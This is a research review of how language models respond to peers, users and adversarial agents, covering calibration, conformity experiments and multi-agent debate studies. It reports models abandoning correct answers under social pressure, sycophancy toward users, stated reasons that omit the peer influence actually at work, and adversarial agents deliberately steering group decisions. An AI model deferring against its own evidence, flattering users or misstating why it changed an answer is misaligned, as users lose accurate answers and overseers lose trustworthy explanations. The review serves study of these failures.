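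The probabilities can also be too extreme. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had to divide the log odds of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by 3.3 to make its confidence roughly match its accuracy. On a question with two options, that lowers a raw 99% to about 80%.

When a model's probabilities are hidden, a researcher can estimate its confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs. Thirty identical answers in a row don't prove certainty, because a model that answers differently 10% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 24 attempts. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that a model may also repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact.

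The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, most of all on difficult tests, but that they are substantially underconfident on easy ones. Stated confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, which hides part of the difference between unreliable and reliable answers. It also depends on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer,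 while the model's probabilities better indicate whether the answer is right.

### How plausible is the peer's answer?

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) compared how often a model switched answers with the probabilities it gave the options. They gave GPT-4o-mini six sets of multiple-choice questions, three factual and three on opinions or social situations, and recorded its probability for every option. They then showed it one peer's answer, picked from the model's own ranking of the options. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, first across all six sets and then on two of the factual ones. Without a peer's answer, the model answered 45% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which have about ten options each, and 93% of the ARC-Challenge questions.

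| The peer's answer | All six sets | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourite | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Its second choice | 48% | 51% | 9% |
| Its least likely option | 29% | 25% | 4% |

Cho and his co-authors call the probability a model assigns to its first answer "self-confidence". "Perceived confidence" is the probability it assigned to the peer's option before seeing the peer's answer. They found that the model changed its answer most often when self-confidence was low and perceived confidence was high, and concluded that the gap between the two drives conformity.

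Bayes' rule predicts much the same pattern, because the ratio of these two probabilities gives the odds that the peer has to overcome. Suppose a model is 60% sure of A, and a peer's answer of B carries a weight of 7. If the model gives B a probability of 30%, the odds are only 2 to 1 and it should switch to B. If it gives B only 5%, the odds are 12 to 1 and it should keep A. So it is not a sign of poor reasoning that models switch more often when the peer gives their second choice. The 25% switching rate on MMLU-Pro when the peer gives the least likely option is more suspicious, although it counts changes to any other option, not just to the peer's.

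The peers in this test did not express any level of confidence, so the result doesn't conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's on stated certainty. But the term "perceived confidence" is easy to misread, and Qu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that confident peers are more persuasive.

Cho and colleagues also varied the description of a peer that gave the model's second choice as its answer. The model changed 51% of its answers when the peer had a graduate degree, compared with 46% when the peer had a high school diploma. Describing the peer as an expert in the question's field had a larger effect on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, where it raised the share of changed answers from 46% to 72%. On MMLU-Pro, the same description raised the share by only 7 percentage points.

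Peers who named the model's second choice lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro only from 45% to 41%, although half the answers changed. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected an error. Part of the loss comes from the experiment's design, since a peer who names the model's second choice is wrong whenever the model is right. Four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also changed their answers more often when peers named their second choice than when peers named the least likely option.

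### Format and order

In a second experiment, several peers agreed with the model while others named its second choice. The prompt presented the peers' answers in one of five formats: counts for each side, percentages, names grouped by answer, each peer's answer separately, or each peer's answer with a reason. On factual questions, the model changed 21% or 22% of its answers in the four formats without reasons and 30% when the peers gave reasons.

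The formats differed more in how closely the model followed the balance of opinion. When the prompt gave percentages, the correlation between changing an answer and the number of agreeing minus disagreeing peers was −0.37 on factual questions and −0.56 on opinion questions. It weakened to −0.14 and −0.33 when the prompt listed peers one by one, and to −0.07 and −0.15 when it included reasons. Relying less on the count makes sense if the reasons are informative, but it is harder to justify when the prompt only replaces "60% of agents" with a list of the same agents.

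The model changed its answer more when the prompt presented the disagreeing peers first, even though order should not matter when all the peers answered independently. A preference for whatever it read last cannot explain this, because the supporting answers came last.

Cho's team then tested the factors that encourage switching together, in groups of five copies of the model. Each group answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions, chosen because no option had a probability of 80% or more, and each copy revised its answer once after seeing the other four. In the "strong" version, peers were described as having graduate degrees and gave reasons, and disagreeing answers appeared first. In the "weak" version, peers were described as having high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and agreeing answers appeared first. A group got credit for a question only if all five copies ended on the right answer.

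| Condition | Unanimous groups | Unanimous and right | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, no contact | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no contact | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Contact, weak version | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Contact, strong version | 54% | 29% | 54% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, complicates the paper's conclusion that well-designed peer influence improves group accuracy. The strong version scores best because more of its groups agreed than when the agents reasoned alone, but its unanimous answers were much less reliable. Its advantage over the weak version may also come from real evidence in the reasons rather than a greater willingness to conform. Telling the agents to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn" hardly changed how often they switched on these questions.

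### Why models can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They recorded its calibrated confidence, then asked again with advice from a fictional language model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or gave "xx" in place of an answer. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

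When the adviser contradicted it, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Seeing its own answer gave Gemma no new information but raised its confidence to about 21 points above the level the evidence justified.

The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the visible answer as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed it to another model of similar size, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The effect persisted in a version with invented cities, where the prompt contained all the latitudes. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, so it was not just favouring text in the prompt over its memory. This fits Ni and Zou's finding that a small model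 conformed far less when its earlier answer was visible.

Yet Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. With two options, an ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares that threshold with Gemma's, which is the confidence below which it switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
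|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma treated an adviser that was right 50% of the time as if it were right 77% of the time. Imperfect calibration could shift these thresholds somewhat, but is unlikely to shift them by 30 points. Gemma did take the adviser's stated accuracy into account, switching more often when it was higher. On average, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. When Gemma could see its first answer, the ratio for contrary advice was still 2.0 after Kumaran's team removed the boost from seeing that answer.

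These averages allow a rough calculation of how the two biases combine. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure the answer is A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says it is B.

1. An ideal observer loses 17 points of confidence in A and keeps it at 63%.
2. Gemma with its answer hidden loses 2.58 times as much, or 43 points, which leaves A at 37%, so it switches to B.
3. Gemma with its answer in view loses 34 points to the advice but gains 21 from seeing its answer, which leaves A at 67%, so it keeps A.

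In the third case the errors nearly cancel, as they did in the experiment. Confidence in contradicted answers ended 30 points below the ideal when the answer was hidden, but only 9 points above it when the answer was visible. A model can therefore seem to judge well when its answer is visible, even though both of its reactions are misjudged.

GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it than when it was hidden. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to contrary advice, but o1-preview could not be tested for this because its probabilities were not available. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all, so the pattern does not hold for every model. The team published a version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

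### When a model repeats an answer every time

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. They then told the model that other AI agents had all given the same plausible wrong answer, and its accuracy fell to 33.8% despite its earlier consistency.

They suspected that some of the answers were isolated facts with little related knowledge to support them. One question asked which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. The model always answered Queen Emma, but when they asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii, it said no. After a peer stated, correctly, that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the founder.

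To measure this kind of support, they wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts, asking about properties of the right answer, consequences of it, or how it differs from similar things. The resulting score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, multiplies the share of right answers to the original question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

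If a model always answers the original question and seven of eight related ones correctly, but gets the eighth right only 10% of the time, its score is 0.1^(1/8), or about 0.75. If it never answers one of the related questions correctly, its score is zero.

Xu's team then took only the facts that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows how much accuracy fell for each group when the prompt contained one misleading contribution from a peer.

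| Model | Low neighbour consistency | High neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Repetition could not have separated these groups, because every answer in them had a perfect record. The related questions add information that repetition does not provide, but determining which measure predicts better overall would require comparing them on facts with varying records. The high-scoring facts were also better known and easier, so the score may partly measure familiarity. Computing the score also requires the right answers, so a designer cannot compute it for a question whose answer is unknown.

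The fall to 33.8% is probably not typical. In the main experiment, the same model was still right on about 60% of the low-scoring facts and 80% of the high-scoring ones after ten peers contradicted it. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their accuracy figures exclude refusals, which Qwen3-30B-Thinking gave more often on low-scoring facts, so the table may understate how many right answers that model lost.

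### Do unsure models conform?

Models generally yield more often when they are less confident in their answers. Gemma changed its less confident answers more often even after Kumaran's team had accounted for the advice and the visibility of its answer, and GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Hussain and Nielbo's lucky-guess check also supports this tendency, as does the higher conformity in subjects where models are weaker.

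Whether a model yields depends on more than its confidence. When Gemma could not see its answer, it almost always switched below a certain confidence threshold and firmly resisted switching above it. The threshold rose with the adviser's stated accuracy. At 85% confidence, Gemma usually kept its answer if the adviser was described as right half the time, but usually switched if the adviser was described as right 60% of the time. In Cho's experiment, how likely a model was to yield at a given level of self-confidence depended on how plausible it found the peer's option.

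How researchers measure confidence also matters, because all three measures usually describe the model when it sees only the question, while yielding happens in a longer prompt that includes a rival answer. Thirty identical samples show that the model rarely produces the rival answer unprompted, but not how it would choose once someone else has suggested it. This may be why the model can abandon such answers so easily.

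### Confidence after a switch

A model that switches from A to B must have become more confident in B, but whether it should end up surer of B than it had been of A depends on the peers. With two options, a model that is 65% sure of A and hears B from an adviser with 70% accuracy should switch, but then be only 56% sure of B. It should end up surer than before only if the adviser's odds of being right exceed the square of the model's original odds on A. A model that was 80% sure of A would need an adviser who is right more than 94% of the time. Several independent peers can together raise its confidence this much, as in the earlier example where four of them made the model 99% sure of B.

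Kumaran's experiment suggests indirectly that Gemma was too sure of the answers it adopted from an adviser. With only two options, any confidence that one lost went to the other. When Gemma could not see its first answer and the adviser contradicted it, it therefore gave the adviser's answer about 30 points more confidence than an ideal observer would have. This average includes the 15% of cases in which Gemma did not switch, so it does not directly measure confidence in adopted answers. If Gemma is overconfident in them, a vote that weights answers by confidence would give them too much influence.

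An adopted answer may also become harder to change once the next prompt shows it as the model's own. Kumaran's team tested something similar with a task that Gemma could do perfectly, deciding which of two numbers was even. They showed Gemma the wrong answer as its own earlier answer and asked again. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma replaced the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and otherwise kept it.

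## Why do models give way?

A model's confidence helps predict when it will yield but does not explain why. At least four explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

A model may give way because it treats its peers' answers as evidence. If so, it should change its answer more readily when it is unsure or the peers' answer is plausible, give less weight to unreliable sources, and keep its answer when its own evidence settles the question.

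A model may also have learned to defer. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer answers that match their own views, a model gets better ratings by agreeing. It might then carry the habit of agreeing with users over to its peers. If so, how much a model yields should depend on who seems to be speaking, and models should yield more after this training than before it.

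A simpler possibility is that models are copying. Language models tend to repeat what is in their prompts, so an answer may become more likely just because it appears there. If so, where the answer came from and how well it was argued should make little difference.

Finally, simply being asked again may lead a model to change its answer, perhaps because people usually ask again when something was wrong. If so, the model would change some answers even when nobody suggests an alternative, and its new answers would not favour the option its peers named.

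Earlier results count against simple versions of all four explanations. Qu and colleagues' models changed a quarter of their answers when all six peers were merely unsure, so a second look does matter. But it doesn't explain why Hussain and Nielbo's models, when they abandoned an answer, mostly switched to the option their peers had named. Copying alone cannot explain why the six models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested did not move towards a repeated word whose meaning was far from their favourite. Zhu's team found that models trained to follow instructions yielded less than raw ones, and Soffer's team found that a wrong AI majority was more persuasive than a wrong human one. One would expect the opposite of both results if training on human approval were the main cause. Peers' membership of Group Blue also influenced models' answers, which would not happen if models only weighed evidence.

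### A receiver with its own evidence

Gong and colleagues designed their September 2026 experiment to separate several of these explanations. One agent, usually GPT-4o mini, drafted an answer with its reasoning, and a second, the receiver, gave the final answer. The receiver also had the best possible evidence of its own.

The researchers used five sets of tasks. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, DROP tests reading comprehension, and BIRD requires writing a database query. The five receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model also did every task without the draft.

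Across the 25 combinations of receiver and task set, the receivers could solve 2,667 items alone, and the draft overturned 297 of these answers (11.1%). The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD. These figures understate how often a wrong draft misleads, because they include items for which the draft was right. In the combinations where the researchers could check, 250 of 279 overturned answers followed a wrong draft. The other 29 followed a right one, so instability probably accounts for a small part of the total.

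The researchers then examined 82 overturned answers and found that the receiver had adopted the sender's own wrong answer in 77 of them (94%). They estimate that chance would produce a match about 20% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, since models often make the same mistakes, but even the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues measured on four-option questions is well below 94%.

### What the controls weaken

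Gong and colleagues tested whether reviewing an answer was enough to cause the losses. They had the receivers review their HotpotQA answers with and without a draft, using the same number of calls. When the draft was wrong, GPT-4o mini answered 34 questions correctly only without it and 5 correctly only with it. The counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek and 4 and 0 for Kimi, though Kimi's are too small to be conclusive. Reconsidering an answer therefore explains little of the harm here, but it may explain more in the small models that Qu and colleagues tested.

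In another control, a separate model rewrote each draft to reach the opposite conclusion, keeping its format and many of the facts it cited. When the researchers reversed correct drafts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 36 points on HotpotQA, 39 on MuSiQue and 72 on 2WikiMultihopQA. When they reversed wrong drafts, it rose by 23, 42 and 46 points. Accuracy moved in the same directions in all 11 combinations they tested. This further weakens the second-look explanation, because the receiver had a draft to review each time and only the draft's content changed. The control doesn't show whether the receiver weighed the evidence or copied the conclusion, because the rewriting changed both the argument and the conclusion.

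A smaller edit comes closer to doing so. It changed only the final answer of a correct draft and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, so the rest of the reasoning still supported the correct answer. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, this overturned 49 of 392 answers that three receivers had got right on their own, with Kimi accounting for only 5 of the 49. On BIRD, it overturned 1 of 113.

A careful reader would distrust a draft whose reasoning points to one answer and whose last line gives another, so the 49 changes suggest copying more than sound weighing of evidence. But the receivers kept seven out of eight answers on those two sets. The argument clearly mattered too. On HotpotQA, the small edit lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 9 points and the full rewrite lowered it by 36, although the two tests did not use exactly the same questions.

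To test deference, the researchers used the same wrong draft each time and changed how the prompt introduced it. The table shows how often the receivers, after seeing the draft, incorrectly answered HotpotQA questions that they could get right alone.

| What the receiver saw | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Draft from "a teammate" | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
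| Draft from "an unverified tool" | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Draft with no source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Teammate's draft, with an instruction to put evidence first | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

The four versions with a draft show no statistically significant differences, so loyalty to a teammate cannot be the main cause. The result is also hard to reconcile with the evidence explanation, because a model that weighed its sources should have trusted an unverified tool less. But each percentage is based on only 64 to 70 questions, so the test could have missed a small effect. The receiver also got every version in a message from the user. A model trained to please users might accept anything they pass on, whatever its label, and this control would not detect that.

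Letting the receiver answer from its evidence before it saw the draft did not help either. Right drafts still helped and wrong ones still did harm on all four sets of questions. This counts against one version of the copying explanation, in which the model adopts the draft because it reads it before forming its own answer. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the receiver could still see its first answer, since Kumaran's team found that models hold on to their answers when they can see them.

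Some of the best support for the evidence explanation comes from wrong drafts that still helped the receiver. On MuSiQue, 87 wrong drafts by Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points. In 86% of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, so the receiver must have used the intermediate steps and rejected the conclusion. Receivers also did better when a warning identified the evidence that a wrong draft contradicted, but not when the warning described an invented contradiction.

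The results best fit a receiving model that uses the draft's content but gives too much weight to its stated conclusion. Gong and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model weighs both the draft and its own evidence but does so poorly, or lets the draft replace its own reasoning.

### Why might labels matter only beside bare answers?

Group labels strongly affected whom the models followed in Soffer and colleagues' tests, and titles had a smaller effect in Qu and colleagues' tests, but labels made no measurable difference in Gong and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps a model relies on a label when it has little else to judge an answer by. A bare "B" doesn't show how a peer arrived at it, so any hint about the peer may sway the model. A draft with quoted passages and intermediate steps can be persuasive or unpersuasive by itself, so a label adds less.

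This is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways. Soffer's team used seven peers instead of one sender and told the model which group it belonged to. The labels "teammate" and "unverified tool" may also be weak. An experimenter could test this by attaching the same labels to bare answers and to reasoned drafts, with the same models and questions. If the guess is right, the labels should have less effect as the reasoning becomes more detailed.

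### The reasons that models give

Gong and colleagues also asked four receiver models to reason step by step, and classified 112 cases in which a model still abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong draft. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mostly wrote no real reasoning. But in 97% of DeepSeek-V3.2's cases and 100% of Kimi K2.6's, the model cited relevant evidence before adopting the wrong conclusion.

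Asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind*, DeepSeek correctly answered Laurence Olivier without a draft, but after seeing a draft that named Rhett Butler, it took the question to be about the characters. In another case, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks" the wrong director, then followed it "for consistency". Asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, it cited a 2005 league win after seeing a draft and left out a 2010 cup win that it had found without one.

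These receivers had found the evidence, so they failed at a later step. The examples seem to range from open deference to selective reading, but the researchers could not reliably tell whether a model had noticed the conflict or explained it away. What a model writes may also differ from what determines its answer.

Weng and colleagues took 514 BenchForm cases in which Llama3-70B or Qwen2-72B had changed its answer, then asked the model why it had chosen that answer, what it thought of the others' answers and what it would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and gave a different answer in 151. Qwen2-72B's replies acknowledged it in only 7 of 260 cases and gave a different answer in 32.

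Llama3-70B may just be more likely to agree with whatever a question implies. Asking what it thought of the others' answers implies that they mattered, and asking what it would choose next suggests that it might change its answer again. Some of Qwen2-72B's denials may be accurate, because the cases include correct answers it gave up in the Doubt test, where it moved away from the group. They also include switches to the right answer, which it could have reached by thinking again.

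*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) points to the same difficulty with a different test. Hu collected Qwen2.5-7B's written justifications for 452 changes of answer, 333 of them harmful, and trained a classifier to tell harmful changes from beneficial ones by the words used. It did no better than guessing, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier relied on word frequencies, so a reader who followed the arguments might do better.

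Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an unrefereed study from October 2026 in which the security company Check Point reported a similar gap between what influenced agents and the reasons they gave. Agents swayed by their peers in that study never named them as the reason, though they usually gave no reason at all.

### Peers and users

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth "sycophancy", and often attribute it to training on human approval. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong belief that a user plainly stated 63.7% of the time on average. It also cites research in which models changed right answers to wrong ones in 14.7% of cases when users disagreed. These rates vary about as much as those for peers, and the methods differ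 too much to show whether users or peers have more influence.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined how far uncertainty explains why models yield to users. The researchers sampled seven models 50 or 100 times per question to see how much each model's answers varied. In a separate conversation, the model chose among four options, and the user then suggested a fifth, which was always wrong.

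When a model's answers to a question had varied, it switched to the user's suggestion 30% to 40% of the time on average, depending on the set of questions. When it had given the same answer every time, it still switched 10% to 29% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, the rate on questions it had answered consistently ranged from 5.5% in economics to 16.6% in medical diagnosis. Models also yielded more to plausible suggestions and to users who seemed to be experts, much as they do with peers.

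When a model gives up an answer it had given consistently, Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human approval. But Xu and colleagues showed that a model can repeat an answer every time and still have little related knowledge to support it, so some of these switches may reflect fragile knowledge. Guo and colleagues also tested only models already trained to follow instructions. Isolating the effect of approval training would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

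*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models that give in more to a user also give in more to a group. A general tendency to defer could explain this correlation, but so could weak knowledge, which would make a model easier to sway in both cases.

### Inside the model

A language model processes its prompt in layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers, called activations, into the next. Researchers have begun to compare a model's activations when it yields with its activations when it does not.

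*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* compares the activations of Llama-3.1-8B just before it answers. Pressure from a user and pressure from a group both shifted the activations away from those for a neutral prompt, and in similar directions. The paper concludes that yielding to a user and yielding to a group have a common trigger. They may, but both kinds of prompt contain a rival answer, which could itself explain the similar shift. A prompt that included the same rival answer without attributing it to anyone would help to separate the effect of the answer from that of social pressure. The comparison also reduces thousands of activation values to the few directions in which they vary most, so it can miss differences.

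Bito and colleagues found signs that conforming to social pressure differs from conforming to better evidence inside Llama-3.1-70B. They measured how the model's activations changed when the ballot became open instead of secret, which adds social pressure, and when the peers had seen the room, which makes their opinions better evidence. The two changes pointed in largely different directions up to about the 25th layer, and became much more alike only in the last five layers. The analysis is preliminary, and the difference may reflect wording rather than motives, because the two conditions added different sentences to the prompt and early layers tend to reflect a prompt's wording.

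Researchers also have not settled where in the model the damage occurs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work that found the source of yielding to users in late layers, where the model overrode facts it had learned. Ni and Zou cite a study of simulated peer disagreement that replaced activations from one run with those from another and traced the damage to middle layers. The two studies used different methods, so their results do not show that users and peers affect different parts of a model.

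Hu calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it was right and when it was wrong, then added or subtracted this difference while the model reconsidered its answer. The model saw only how many peers had chosen another option. The intervention changed how often it revised its answers, which suggests that something like a sense of being right influences whether it yields.

Within a moderate range, however, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, differing by less than one percentage point in Llama-3.1-8B. This is unsurprising, since making a model more confident in every answer also makes it more confident in its mistakes. But in Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest push cut harmful revisions to 35% of their usual rate and beneficial ones only to 69%, so the two can be partly separated.

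Ni and Zou searched the activations of models that had yielded for the premise behind their original answer, which nobody had stated in the conversation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that contains Mount Fuji may represent Japan on the way to answering Tokyo. Ni and Zou report that models that yield to a unanimous majority still represent their original premise, which suggests that the majority changes the answer without erasing what led to the first one. This does not show that the model still believes its first answer, because a model can represent a premise without relying on it.

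## How much harm can a few wrong or deceptive peers do?

Peers can be wrong for different reasons. An honest peer tries to answer correctly and sometimes fails. A faulty peer errs often, perhaps because of a bug or a bad source, but has no instruction to mislead. An adversary argues for a wrong answer that someone has chosen for it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) similarly divides agents into reliable, faulty and adversarial ones.

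Peers that make honest mistakes do less harm when they are more accurate. Gong and colleagues used four senders whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%, and the more accurate ones caused the receiver to abandon fewer of its right answers.

An adversary can do more harm than its share of the votes suggests. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, err independently and take a majority vote. The group is right 78% of the time. If an adversary replaces one of them, the group is right only when both remaining agents are, which happens 49% of the time. If the adversary can also talk each of them out of a right answer one time in five, the group is right only 31% of the time. Several adversaries can do further damage by agreeing on one wrong option, while honest mistakes are often spread over different options. A faulty peer does disproportionate harm when other agents build on its work,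 because its error then reaches the result without any vote.

### An agent that consults five peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a "representative" agent that gathers other agents' views and decides on a user's behalf. The agent read five peers' answers in random order, each with a one-sentence reason by default, and then gave its own answer without an explanation. Honest peers tried to solve the problem, while adversarial peers all argued for the same wrong option.

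In the main experiment, the representative and its peers were copies of one model. The table gives the representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over all 1,400 questions.

| Model | Alone | No adversary | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 39.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.4% | 46.6% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
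| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1% | 41.6% | 41.5% | 37.2% | 23.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 28.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 60.7% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.9% | 57.9% | 57.1% | 53.9% | 39.4% | 26.8% | 19.5% |

One adversary among five peers lowered the score by at most 1.8 points, and two lowered it by less than 5. A third lowered it much more, because it gave the wrong option a majority. Each new adversary also replaced an honest peer, which shifted the gap between the right and wrong options by two votes.

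Even so, most representatives did better than they would have by taking a majority vote. When three of the five peers are adversaries who name the same wrong option, a majority vote is always wrong, but GPT-4o answered nearly half of the questions correctly.

The low scores against four or five adversaries are harder to interpret. Ko's team told the representative to base its answer on the other agents' responses, so a model that followed the majority was partly following instructions. On a hard question with ten options, five peers choosing the same answer would also normally be good evidence for it.

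The results on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, are better evidence of a mistake. In half of the test, a short passage gives the answer. On such questions about race and ethnicity, GPT-4o was right 99% of the time alone, 79% with three adversaries and 52% with five. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, also facing GPT-4o adversaries, was right 88% of the time with three and 72% with five. In the other half, the passage doesn't give enough information, and the right response is that nobody can tell. On these questions, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o against three adversaries (67% compared with 88%) and only slightly better against five (28% compared with 24%). Reasoning seems to have helped most when the model could check its peers' answers against the text.

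### Number, capability, length and style

Ko and colleagues also varied the model that played the adversaries, and the length and style of a single adversary's argument. The next table compares the effects on two representatives.

| Change | 7B, MMLU-Pro | 14B, MMLU-Pro | 7B, BBQ | 14B, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one adversary to three | 38.8% to 29.9% | 46.7% to 31.3% | 88.9% to 75.0% | 92.3% to 69.4% |
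| Three adversaries, from Qwen2.5-7B to 14B | 29.9% to 22.6% | 37.4% to 31.3% | 75.0% to 69.7% | 78.9% to 69.4% |
| One adversary, from one sentence to three paragraphs | 38.8% to 36.9% | 46.7% to 46.0% | 88.9% to 85.4% | 92.3% to 87.3% |

The number of adversaries matters most, followed by their capability. Capability had its largest effect on questions about whether a request needs an external tool, where the 14B representative was right 39.0% of the time with three Qwen2.5-7B adversaries but only 8.8% with three 14B adversaries. Even on these questions, the number of adversaries mattered more, since the representative was right 56.0% of the time with a single 14B adversary.

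Ko and colleagues call this effect "perceived expertise", but the representative didn't know which models its peers were and could respond only to what they wrote, so better arguments are a simpler explanation. Ko and colleagues also suggest that a representative is more easily persuaded by adversaries from its own model family, because Qwen2.5-14B sometimes lowered Qwen representatives' scores more than GPT-4o did. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen2.5-14B adversaries lowered the 7B representative's score to 22.6%, compared with 25.2% for GPT-4o. However, Gemma 3 12B, which is from a different family, lowered it to 22.2%.

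Longer arguments did the most harm on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer. On these questions, extending one adversary's reason from a sentence to three paragraphs lowered the 14B model's accuracy by about 10 points. Adding a second adversary with a one-sentence reason lowered it by 16 to 18 points. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

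The adversaries' style of argument had the least consistent effect. Ko and colleagues had three adversaries appeal to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion, and compared each style with neutral reasons. Relative to neutral reasons, no style clearly lowered the 7B representative's accuracy, and some slightly raised it. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy in every subject group of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy on BBQ questions that the passage left unsettled, by up to 7 points from about 94%, but not on those that the passage settled.

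### One persuader in a live debate

Ko's representative decided only once, but an adversary in a debate can keep arguing. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed one adversary among three copies of a model, let them exchange arguments, and took a majority vote in each of three rounds. The adversary voted in every round, so a fall in accuracy between the first and last rounds shows harm beyond its own vote.

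GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the set of questions, while its agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points. GPT-4o largely resisted. Its accuracy changed by between -6 and +9 points, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets. But when the researchers had the GPT-4o adversary choose the most convincing of several drafts, GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, became a loss of 5.

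Honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even when the debate was extended to nine rounds. Adding agents raised accuracy, partly because the adversary's vote counted for less, but accuracy still fell from round to round.

Later work shows that an error can spread even when no agent is told to mislead the others. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, supplying the passage for the same number of answers.

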